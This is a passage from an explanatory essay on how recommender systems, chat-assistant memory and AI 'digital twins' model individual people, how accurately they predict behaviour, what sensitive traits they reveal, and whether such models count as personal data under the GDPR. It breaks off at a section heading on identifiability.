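# Rights over AI Systems' Predictive Models of One's Own Behavior

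## What a predictive model of a person is made of

A predictive model of a person consists of stored information and the software that uses it to predict that person's behavior. Video platforms and social networks build such models to choose what to show next. Advertisers use them to pick an audience, makers of chat assistants use them to fit answers to the user, and a few young companies now sell simulated customers to firms that would otherwise run a survey. The people being modeled seldom see these models. Whether they should be able to see a model of themselves, have it deleted, or refuse to have it made is partly a legal question and partly a moral one, and both parts are hard to answer without knowing what a company holds.

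Elena, a hypothetical but ordinary person, watches judo and cooking videos on YouTube, scrolls through Facebook, plans her holidays with ChatGPT, and last year answered a long survey for a market research panel. An advertising firm lists her as "parent, likely to move house this year". YouTube keeps just over a thousand numbers that its software calculated from her viewing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps notes about her allergies and her dislike of crowded restaurants. The research company has her survey answers and can have a language model answer new questions in her place. Elena could understand the advertiser's label and OpenAI's notes without help. YouTube's numbers would mean nothing to her, and her survey answers would look harmless because the predictions appear only when someone asks the language model a question.

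Each of these models has the same four layers. Raw records are the events as the company logged them, such as a video watched, a message typed or a box ticked. Person-specific state is the part of the system kept for Elena alone, such as a profile, a vector, a memory file or a small set of fine-tuned weights. Shared parameters are weights learned from many people's data and used to make predictions about everyone. Outputs are the predictions themselves, for instance a 73 percent chance that she will click on an article. A company can remove one layer and keep the others. If it erases Elena's vector but keeps her viewing log, it can recompute the vector.

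### Labels and scores

The most familiar form is a database row whose named columns record, for example, a person's age band, an interest in martial arts, and a 0.31 risk of canceling a subscription. Elena provided some of the entries. Others are inferred data, meaning information that someone else derived about her. She never told the advertiser that she has children, but its software inferred this from her purchases.

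Much of the raw material for such labels is simple counts. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an account by Meta engineers of how the company models its users, gives as examples an average of 12 likes a day over 30 days, 80 percent of use on a phone, a liked sports post and a shared food post. Meta counts actions such as likes, comments and shares over several time windows (one day, a week, four weeks). A new like raises the count, and an old one drops out once the window has moved past it. A derived label or score changes only when the company reruns the rule or statistical model behind it, so it can be well out of date. For example, Elena may have moved house in March and still be labeled a likely mover in June.

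Labels also make it easiest to explain the main terms of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Elena is the data subject, the person the data are about. The advertiser is the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as her health, interests, finances or movements. Listing Elena as a likely mover is profiling under any interpretation of that definition, but it takes more legal argument to establish whether a thousand unlabeled numbers are her personal data.

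### User embeddings

A user embedding is a list of numbers, learned from behavior, that places a user in a space where users with similar predicted behavior are close together. Other software can compare two embeddings to find similar people or items, or use an embedding as one input among many.

In a simplified model, Elena's embedding is a vector of two numbers, (1.2, −0.5), and every article has a vector of the same length. To predict whether she will click on an article, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products to get the dot product, *s*. It then turns *s* into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

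- Article A has the vector (1.0, 0.4). The dot product is 1.2 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0, and the probability of a click is 0.73.
- Article B has the vector (−0.6, 1.0). The dot product is 1.2 × (−0.6) + (−0.5) × 1.0 = −1.22, and the probability is 0.23.

Now Elena clicks on B. The prediction was too low by 1 − 0.23 = 0.77, and the standard training rule moves her vector in B's direction by the step size times that error. With a step size of 0.5, her new vector is (1.2, −0.5) + 0.5 × 0.77 × (−0.6, 1.0), or about (0.97, −0.11). Her probability for B rises to 0.33, and her probability for A falls to 0.72. The click also changes her probabilities for every other article in the catalog, including those she has never seen.

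The click can also change predictions about other people. During training, the same rule adjusts the article's vector, in this example moving B from (−0.6, 1.0) to about (−0.14, 0.81). Suppose another reader, Tom, sits at (−1.0, 0.5). His predicted chance of clicking on B falls from 0.75 to 0.63, although he has done nothing. Real systems take far smaller steps and average over enormous numbers of clicks, so no one person's behavior shifts a prediction about a stranger this much. But this is how Elena's behavior affects the shared parameters, which are not labeled with her name.

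A person looking at the pair (0.97, −0.11) could not tell that it represents "judo". Even the company's own staff cannot read embeddings in their normal working form. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) points out that it is hard to audit what information an embedding contains about a user, and offers a way to break embeddings down into readable patterns of behavior.

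YouTube's current system is the best documented. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMinds*, report that it had run on all of YouTube's traffic worldwide for more than nine months. It does not nudge a stored vector click by click, as the toy example does. It works the vector out afresh from the records:

1. The software collects Elena's most recent few thousand watches, with details such as watch time and type of device, and her last 50 searches.
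2. A neural network with 370 million parameters, the encoder, reads this history and produces an embedding of 1,152 numbers.
3. A second network of the same size, the decoder, produces 40 short codes. Each stands for a kind of video that she may want soon, because the engineers trained the networks to predict what users would watch in the following 24 hours.
4. The system writes the embedding and the codes into a fast lookup table and refreshes them every 24 hours. The models that rank videos for the homepage and other parts of the site fetch them from there.

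The embedding takes up 4,608 bytes and the codes 1,280, so the person-specific state is less than six kilobytes, about two or three pages of plain text. If an entry is missing or out of date when a request comes in, the service reads the user's latest history, runs the networks and writes a new entry, so erasing Elena's entry while keeping her history would achieve almost nothing.

A user's vector can change even if she stays away, because YouTube keeps training the shared networks on each day's new data. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues froze the histories of about 40,000 users and compared the outputs of consecutive daily versions of the model. The embeddings pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.990 or higher, where 1 means identical), while the codes scored 0.88 to 0.89 on a measure of matching text. Daily drift is therefore small, at least for the embeddings,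 and nearly all short-run change comes from what the user does.

Meta uses many models to represent each user. Zheng and colleagues count 37 embeddings per user on one of its products, produced by four families of specialist models: one memorizes fine-grained preferences, one combines counters, one tracks the order of a user's actions (mixed martial arts, then wrestling, then jiu-jitsu), and one is trained together with the ranking system that will use its output. Meta computes some of these embeddings on request and caches them for two hours. It computes others in recurring batches for all users and stores them long term. The inputs come from more than one product, so what Elena does with her notifications can affect what appears in her feed.

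The layers are also harder to separate in the memorizing models. Their tables of trained weights, hundreds of gigabytes in size, capture most of the signal about individual users. Some of the information specific to Elena is therefore stored in the trained model itself, and her embedding contains only a compressed version of it.

### The memory of chat assistants

Chat assistants keep their model of a user in words. Talking to an assistant almost never changes the underlying language model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) separates three things that people lump together as memory: what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters; the context, which is the text available to the model during the current exchange; and what the application keeps for later. ChatGPT's notes about Elena are of the third kind. The application saves them in ordinary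 searchable storage, picks out those that seem relevant when she writes again, and places them in the context with her new message, where the model processes them like any other text.

OpenAI has rebuilt this feature twice, according to its 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved short notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that assembles a picture of the user from many past chats. The 2026 version relies on that process and keeps updating Elena's file as time passes, as well as in response to what she types. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after July, a note that the user went to Singapore in July 2026.

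It also draws on more than her chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources as past conversations, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary leaves things out, including details from sources that it does not display individually.

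Most of what is known about the contents of such files comes from users who asked for their own. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people who had used their GDPR right to a copy of their data. They found 2,050 memory entries and traced each to the message that had triggered it. By their count, ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request. About 28 percent contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7 percent contained special category data, the GDPR's term for more sensitive matters such as health, religion or political opinions. Psychological information appeared in 52 percent, such as a note that a user fears failure, particularly over major career decisions.

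These percentages are rough. The 96 percent figure comes from a search for words like "remember" and "store", which would miss requests worded differently. Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the entries into the legal categories, and its labels matched those of human annotators 74 percent of the time on average. The entries are also single notes saved during a chat, an older format from which OpenAI has since moved to a running synthesis. Still, errors of that size are not enough to support the idea that users mostly dictate these files themselves.

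Anthropic's assistant, Claude, handles memory somewhat differently. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory as separate topics during a chat, and the user can read, correct or delete each one. Claude leaves out topics such as health, race, religion and politics unless the user switches them on. It leaves out criminal history, immigration status and government identity numbers even if the user asks for them. Both assistants store person-specific state (the saved memories) separately from the raw records (the chats), so deleting a chat does not by itself delete a memory saved from it.

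The assistant writes most of the notes, so it can record mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake. The system might wrongly infer that the user is no longer allergic, save that, and use it in later suggestions. Information from the notes can also enter the shared parameters. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, in which case Elena's file is no longer cleanly separate from the model everyone uses.

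### Digital twins

A digital twin, as used here, is a language model that is given one person's data, or trained on it, so that it answers or acts as that person would. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should own their twins. It treats the difference between the two methods as irrelevant, since either can give the same result and the techniques keep changing. That is reasonable for an argument about ownership, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to inspect or erase a twin, because the two methods store different things on disk.

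The simpler method is prompting. The operator stores a text about Elena, perhaps an interview transcript or her survey answers, and gives it to a general language model each time somebody asks her twin a question. The text is the person-specific state, and it changes only when the operator adds to it. If Elena changes her mind about something, her twin keeps answering from the old text.

Simile, a startup in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in 2026 at a $2 billion valuation and says it wants to model all eight billion people on earth, according to The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026). It bases its platform on a nationally representative panel run by the polling company Gallup, and its customers include the drinks maker Suntory and the pharmacy and health insurance group CVS Health.

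CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, a 2026 paper on its work with Simile, describes how the twins are made. The operator starts each agent with one consenting person's data, such as interviews and past choices. In an early test by Simile's researchers, an AI interviewer questioned more than 1,000 American adults for two hours each, and the transcripts supplied the agents' data. CVS Health then calibrates its agents with its own records, including old surveys, customer-service contacts and the results of trials on its website. In one project, its researchers asked simulated patients, rather than real ones, why they do not take their medicine as prescribed. The reasons given were confusion over instructions and anxiety about the timing of refills.

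CVS Health also says that its simulations rest on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) mentions a 2025 study by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments. Because the figures match so closely, CVS Health is probably counting people whose answers trained the model's shared parameters. If so, most of those people have no digital twin of their own, and their answers are used to help predict other people's behavior.

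Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on new data, can also be done for a single person. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix *W*, which might measure 4,096 by 4,096 and hold about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, the correction needs only 65,536 numbers. The operator trains these on Elena's writing or choices, does the same for other layers, and stores the full set, called an adapter, under her name. The adapter doesn't reflect her new behavior until someone runs the training again. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares private adapters with personal prompts and leaves the base model's weights unchanged in every variant.

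More than half of a user's adapter can be common to other users, even though it seems highly personal. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) derived 32 common directions from one group of users' adapters and measured how much of other users' adapters lay along them. The share was between 54 and 68 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for 32 random directions.

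They then built a system on that finding. It keeps a bank of shared components, which it selects and mixes according to a user's history and the question at hand. For each new user it trains only eight numbers, compared with 4.19 million for the private adapters they tested it against. It beat every rival method on all 12 measures, across six tasks such as predicting a person's ratings. The system also uses the user's past records whenever it makes a prediction, so the eight numbers don't account for these results alone. Still, the size of the file under Elena's name is a poor guide to how well a company can predict her, because most of the predictive power may lie in what the company has learned from everyone else.

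### Prediction with nothing on file

In the extreme case, this means a system can predict Elena without keeping any state for her. Deng and colleagues come close to this. They used a survey in which people answered hundreds of questions about themselves and said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price, such as a 30-pack of fruit juice for $9.43. An automated procedure used 20 people's answers about 20 of the products to identify which questions mattered for buying decisions. It selected four questions about restraint in spending and three about wanting unusual brands, and wrote short instructions on when each kind of answer should count.

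The researchers then tested this on 30 other people and the 20 remaining products. They gave a small general model, GPT-5.4 nano, the instructions and each person's seven answers, and asked it whether that person would buy a given product. Nobody had trained the model on these people, and it had no vector or adapter for them. Its predictions were correct a little over 62 percent of the time, somewhat more often than when they gave it the full survey transcripts.

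Elena's seven answers are the raw records, the language model and the instructions are the shared layer, and the yes or no is the output. The fourth layer, the person-specific one, is empty, or exists only for the seconds it takes the model to process the prompt. An operator that then discards the prompt has no model of Elena to show her or delete, but it can make the same prediction again whenever someone enters her seven answers.

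## How well these models predict one individual, and what they reveal

The 62 percent score that Deng and colleagues reached with seven answers per shopper is hard to judge on its own. If 60 percent of people would turn down the pack of juice, a program that predicts "no" for everyone is right 60 percent of the time without using any information about individual shoppers. Published scores for digital twins often look high because much of the score comes from predicting what people in general do. Someone like Elena has more reason to want a model deleted if it distinguishes her from other people than if it would give the same answer for her neighbor.

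### Measures of accuracy

Absolute accuracy is the simplest measure. For questions with a fixed list of answers, it can be the share that the model gets exactly right. For answers on a scale, researchers usually divide the distance between the predicted and real answers by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If Elena answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

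Normalized accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency. Researchers ask participants the same questions again, typically at least two weeks later, and divide the model's accuracy by the participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers. A score of 1 means the model predicts people's first answers as well as their own second answers do.

Correlation across people measures whether a model can tell people apart. Researchers compute it for one question at a time. It is high when people with higher predicted answers also gave higher real answers, and zero when predicted and real answers are unrelated.

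An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Elena, Tom and two other people, Ruth and Omar, rate the statement "I would pay more for food grown nearby" from 1 to 5.

| | Elena | Tom | Ruth | Omar | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | | |
| Same people, two weeks later | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.875 | none |
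| Model B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Model A predicts the average for everyone. It is off by one point for Elena and Tom and right for the other two, so its average error is 0.5 on a scale with a range of 4, and its accuracy is 0.875. The four people reproduced their own answers with the same accuracy, so Model A gets a perfect normalized accuracy of 1, even though it contains no information about any of them. Model B is less accurate because it predicts one point too low for everyone, but it ranks the four people correctly.

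Some researchers instead compute the correlation across questions for one person, and Model A does well on that measure too. Suppose a second statement is so unpopular that its average rating is 1.5. Model A's prediction falls from 4 for the first statement to 1.5 for the second, and the answers of Elena, Tom and nearly everyone else probably fall too.

### Tests on survey answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of digital twins, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 American adults 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background, which took almost two and a half hours over four sessions. The researchers held back each person's answers to 88 questions, drawn from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a survey about buying 40 products. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, the person's other answers as text and had it predict those 88.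 In the last session, participants answered the 88 questions again.

The twins' accuracy was 71.7 percent. Participants reproduced their own answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the twins' normalized accuracy, the ratio of the two, was about 88 percent. This ratio overstates how closely the twins resemble the people they model, because random guessing scored 59.2 percent, since even a random answer on a scale is often not far off. The twins covered a little over half of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency.

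Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tried Model A's method on the same data. When they rebuilt the scoring, predicting the average of other participants' answers reached 92.6 percent of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0 percent. The average also beat the language models in three other survey datasets, with a lead of 1.1 to 2.9 points across all four. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the language model did not have. Still, the twins' score is poor evidence that they capture the person, because a method that ignores the person can beat it.

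In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, using new questions. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.748 when given a person's full record and 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, a difference that chance could easily produce. With no information about the person it scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

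The hours of questions barely improved the twins' accuracy, but they did help the model distinguish between people. The average correlation across people was 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information about the person. On one outcome, how far people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The average is still low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but their best average correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down to zero.

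Random answering explains only part of the twins' errors, because the twins also miss most of what stays the same in a person's answers over a month. Ahn and colleagues could measure this because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered the same questions twice. They took each person's distance from the average answer and found that 61.2 percent of its variation was stable between the two occasions. Of that, 6.4 points came from some people answering higher than others on everything. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of this question-specific part, while the language model, which had not seen that answer, recovered about a tenth.

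The survey records contained more predictive information than the language model used. Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and trained it on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Its predictions accounted for 15.4 percent of the variation around the average, compared with 5.3 percent for the language model. A twin that predicts poorly therefore doesn't prove that the records behind it are harmless, because a different method may extract more from the same answers.

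### Where individual signal appears

The strongest results for individuals come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the two-hour-interview test that preceded Simile's platform. Their earlier figures are still the most quoted. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) lists them as normalized accuracies of 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with the interview and survey answers together on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Demographics alone gave 0.74. The scores were 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for economic games, in which participants divide or invest real money.

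The current version of the work uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw scores. The participants were 1,052 American adults, and the figures are the share of 150 General Social Survey questions on which the prediction matched the person's answer exactly:

- the most common answer for everyone, 59.3 percent
- demographics only, 60.4 percent
- survey answers, 69.3 percent
- interview, 69.4 percent
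- interview and survey answers together, 72.8 percent
- the participants themselves two weeks later, 79.5 percent.

Dividing the last two gives a normalized accuracy of about 0.92. The same division gives 0.75 for predicting the most common answer, which again shows that much of a normalized score requires no information about the individual. But the gap between the two scores is large and hard to explain unless the simulation used such information. In a further check on 200 participants, the combined simulation agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time. The demographic simulation agreed with the person 61 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 75 percent of the time.

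In economic games, however, two-hour interviews about people's lives did not improve predictions of how they would handle money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

The transcripts probably explain much of why the method works on attitudes and fails on games. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they are unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The full two hours of interview aren't needed, since the interview simulation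 still scored 67.1 percent with a random 80 percent of each transcript deleted.

Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in data where the twins performed poorly overall. On ten questions about support for public policies, the language model recovered question-specific signal equal to 13.4 percent of the variation around the average. On 29 other questions, the figure was 0.4 percent, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. The records included each person's party, ideology and religion, which are relevant to policy views but do little to predict how someone will answer a probability puzzle. But in Peng and colleagues' new studies, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

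Most of the other 2026 studies fit this account. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions from the same panel. They found correlations across people of up to 0.590, far above Peng and colleagues' average. The panel covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, so many of its answers are probably facts about a person's circumstances that can be inferred from their other answers. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that a selection of relevant answers predicted personality nearly as well as everything on file.

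*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of the bias experiments in Twin-2K-500, which have little to do with what the records contain. In one of them, people choose differently depending on whether the researcher describes an outcome as a gain or a loss. The twins reproduced that effect on average, at nearly the right size, but the correlation between twins and people within each group was 0.003. The twins would have been adequate for a market researcher who wanted the average, but in this experiment they gave no information about how any one participant would answer.

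Two studies found that personal data helped less than this account would suggest. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used people's pre-2023 answers to a Dutch panel to predict their later answers. The gain was only about six points, even though this material is close to ideal. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in personality questionnaires from people's Facebook posts. Including the posts did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the models were older or because posts are a noisy guide to personality.

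| Study | Models tested | Result for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5; Qwen3.5-27B | 12 points above demographics on attitudes, no gain on economic games |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and a third open-weight model | Correlation across people up to 0.590 |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exact matches up from 48 percent to at most 54 percent |
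| Zhang and Ma | Three DeepSeek V3 and V4 models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 Max | On Twin-2K-500, correlations across people mostly below 0.30 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini; in a second test also GPT-5.4, two Qwen and two Llama models | Median correlation of 0.028 in the 12 experiments |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral | No consistent gain from a person's posts |

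Model quality does not distinguish the strong results from the weak ones. GPT-5.4 is among the models with weak results, and the open-weight Qwen 3 is among those with strong ones. Training a model on other people's answers helps, at least on the questions covered in training. Park and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-27B from 69.0 to 75.2 percent this way, above Claude Opus 5.5. But when Ahn and colleagues examined another model, which its developers had trained on 170 social-science experiments, its predictions accounted for 7.6 percent of the variation around the average in those experiments and 0.7 percent in 40 new ones.

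### Political ideology in X's recommendations

Outsiders can rarely inspect what a recommender has learned about its users. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) got around this by using X's recommendations to rebuild an approximation of its user embedding in four steps.

1. They recruited volunteers in France, 682 of whom provided usable data, and gave them a browser extension that recorded the accounts X suggested under "Who to follow". Between January 2023 and May 2024 it collected 2,549,008 suggestions. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, which together with the volunteers made 26,509 accounts.
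2. They took the design from papers by X's own engineers. Each account has a vector of 256 numbers, and each type of link, such as "follows" or "gets as a suggestion", has a vector too. To score a possible link from one account to another, the system adds the first account's vector to the link's vector and takes the dot product with the second account's vector.
3. They started from random numbers and adjusted them until real links scored high and invented links scored low. The real links were 110,164 suggestions and 4.4 million cases of one account following another. For each real link they made up three false ones, some of them to friends of friends whom X had not suggested.
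4. They tested the result on suggestions that they had held back. Given one friend of a friend that X had suggested and one that it had not, the rebuilt model scored the suggested one higher 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Simple rules, such as suggesting the most popular friends of friends, did worse than guessing.

Nothing in this procedure involved politics. To look for a political pattern, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took left-right scores for French users from an existing dataset, which covered 8,249 of the accounts. The dataset's makers had estimated the scores from the members of parliament each user follows and calibrated them with experts' ratings of the parties. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then searched the 256-dimensional space for the direction along which accounts' positions correlated most strongly with these scores.

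In the earlier toy example, Elena's embedding after her click was (0.97, −0.11). Suppose someone finds that left-right ideology runs along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Her position on it is the dot product, 0.97 × 0.6 − 0.11 × 0.8, or about 0.49, which would put her somewhat to the right. The same calculation gives a score for every other user.

On the rebuilt X embedding, the correlation between position and left-right score was 0.887. The correlations were almost as high for hostility to elites (0.863) and interest in news (0.848), but lower for age (0.562) and gender (0.384). Age and gender do not explain the political result, because accounts' positions on the left-right direction correlated only weakly with their positions on the age and gender directions. The parties' followers also fell in the expected order. Those who follow politicians from the left-wing La France Insoumise were to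 the left of those who follow the centrist Renaissance, who were to the left of those who follow the right-wing Rassemblement National.

The figure of 0.887 needs some caution because the ideology scores come from whom people follow, and the researchers also used follow links to rebuild the embedding, so the two are not independent. They reply that X uses follow links as well, and that if part of its input is enough to learn ideology, the whole system can learn it. This argument is convincing about what a system of this design learns, but it doesn't establish how accurately X's actual vectors place a given person. The accounts were also far from typical. Half had about 8,000 followers or more, and only people who follow at least three members of parliament have an ideology score. Elena, whose interests are judo and cooking, might be much harder to place.

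To remove ideology, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then subtracted the part of each account's vector that lies along the left-right direction. For Elena, this means subtracting 0.49 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves about (0.67, −0.51) and puts her at zero on that direction. Fainter traces of ideology can remain along other directions, so they repeated the search and subtraction until they found no statistically significant correlation.

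They computed 50 suggestions for each account with the original vectors and 50 with the cleaned ones. With ideology removed, the suggested accounts were spread 0.477 standard deviations more widely from left to right, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. The topics these accounts posted about hardly changed (a cosine similarity of 0.948), and neither did the match in interest in news. Removing left-right ideology changed the list of suggestions more than removing any other attribute they tried.

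This was a simulation, so no user saw the new suggestions, and similar topics are only a rough sign that people would have liked them. The method also removes only what a straight line through the space can capture, so more complicated patterns may survive. Even so, the result suggests an option between keeping a model of a person and deleting it, which is to remove one sensitive attribute and keep the rest usable.

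A platform that finds the direction in order to remove the attribute can also read the attribute from it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that a platform could use the direction to pick out users for political advertising. Whether an unlabeled direction in a vector counts as data about political opinions is a legal question, but a company that holds the vectors and a few thousand scored accounts can find the direction.

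### Harm from accurate and inaccurate models

X's 0.887 measures how well one trait can be read from a vector, while the survey twins' 0.197 measures how well a twin predicts answers to new questions, so the two numbers don't show that X's model of a person is over four times as good. The 70 percent in the X study refers to predicting X's suggestions, and the study did not test whether the rebuilt model could predict what a user does next. A fair comparison would need the same people and the same behavior, and none of these studies makes one.

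Models trained on behavior learn from two sources that a prompted twin often lacks: the person's own past choices of the kind being predicted, and other people's responses to the same item. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that both are valuable, since a person's own earlier answer recovered several times as much as the twin did, and the regression that learned from other people's answers did about three times as well. A recommender also gets feedback with every click, whereas when a twin is wrong about Elena, the company may never learn of it unless it asks her. But a recommender predicts only a few kinds of action on one platform, while a twin will answer any question, even when the file contains no basis for an answer.

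A model can harm Elena by accurately revealing what she has chosen not to tell. Even if she has never posted about politics, it can infer her position from the accounts she follows. In an interview, she may avoid a question and then answer it indirectly ten minutes later. The model doesn't have to be accurate in general to do this. A twin that is useless at predicting her choices in an economic game may still be right about her religion or her views on immigration, and an employer or a government could use those predictions against her.

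Inaccurate models do harm when someone acts on their errors, and twins' errors tend to run in particular directions. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine that carries a 5 percent risk of death to avoid a 10 percent risk from a disease. About 45 percent of the participants refused, but only 4 percent of their twins' answers were refusals. Zhang and Ma found refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent with more recent models. CVS Health, which uses simulated patients, relies on its own calibration to remove this bias, if it can. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers were more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the participants' were, and the twins' ratings of targeted advertising treated it as less of an intrusion on privacy. A company that used twins to find out whether its customers mind being profiled would therefore underestimate their objections,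 an error in the company's favor.

The models are also less accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found twins less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education, or political views away from the center. Park and colleagues combined interviews with surveys and found smaller gaps by income and education, under three percentage points, so richer data may fix part of the problem. Jia and colleagues found little difference by age or gender, but their results were worst for people with rare patterns of answers. In Di Cursi and colleagues' tests, the models often placed people with extreme personalities near the middle. People with unusual opinions are thus the most likely to have twins that give ordinary answers, and a company that uses twins instead of a survey will miss those opinions.

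If Elena's twin is wrong, she can gain from seeing and correcting it, although every correction gives the company more data about her. If it is right, there is nothing to correct, and she would instead need the model deleted, its sensitive part removed, or the company stopped from using it.

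## When a model of a person counts as that person's data

Under the EU's GDPR, Elena can ask a company to show her a model, delete it or stop using it only if the model is her personal data. To qualify, it must be information, it must relate to a person, and someone must be able to identify that person. If any of these three conditions is not met, she has none of these rights over the model, however accurately it predicts her behavior.

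### Information that relates to a person

Almost any stored model, even a wrong one, contains information in the legal sense. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) gives the example of a database that lists a man named John as female. The entry is false, but it is still John's personal data. So a twin's mistaken answer about Elena's religion is as much her data as a correct one would be.

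Whether the information relates to Elena is a harder question, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has sometimes interpreted this requirement narrowly. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis that officials had written about their cases. The Court held that the facts about an applicant in such a document were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the Court, had made the same distinction between someone's address, which is personal data, and an analysis of where that person is legally domiciled, which is not. YouTube could similarly argue that Elena's viewing log is about her but the embedding is only YouTube's analysis of the log.

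*Nowak* (2017) makes that argument hard to sustain. Peter Nowak had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked for his exam script. The CJEU held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments met this test, but the exam questions did not. Much like an inference, the comments were judgments that someone else had formed about Nowak from material he had supplied.

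Reading the two judgments together, Custers and Vrabec suggest that an inference about a person is personal data, but the model that produced it is not. They warn against relying too heavily on the cases, since neither involved an algorithm. Their suggestion still fits the layers of Elena's models fairly well. Her labels, scores and embedding would be her data, and the shared parameters usually would not.

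The reference to purpose and effect worries some lawyers because it has no obvious limit. Purtova (2018) argued in *The law of everything* that as sensors and data analysis spread, nearly all information will plausibly relate to somebody, and data protection law will then apply to everything. In practice, the definition's main limit is that someone must be able to identify the person.

### Who has to be able to identify her

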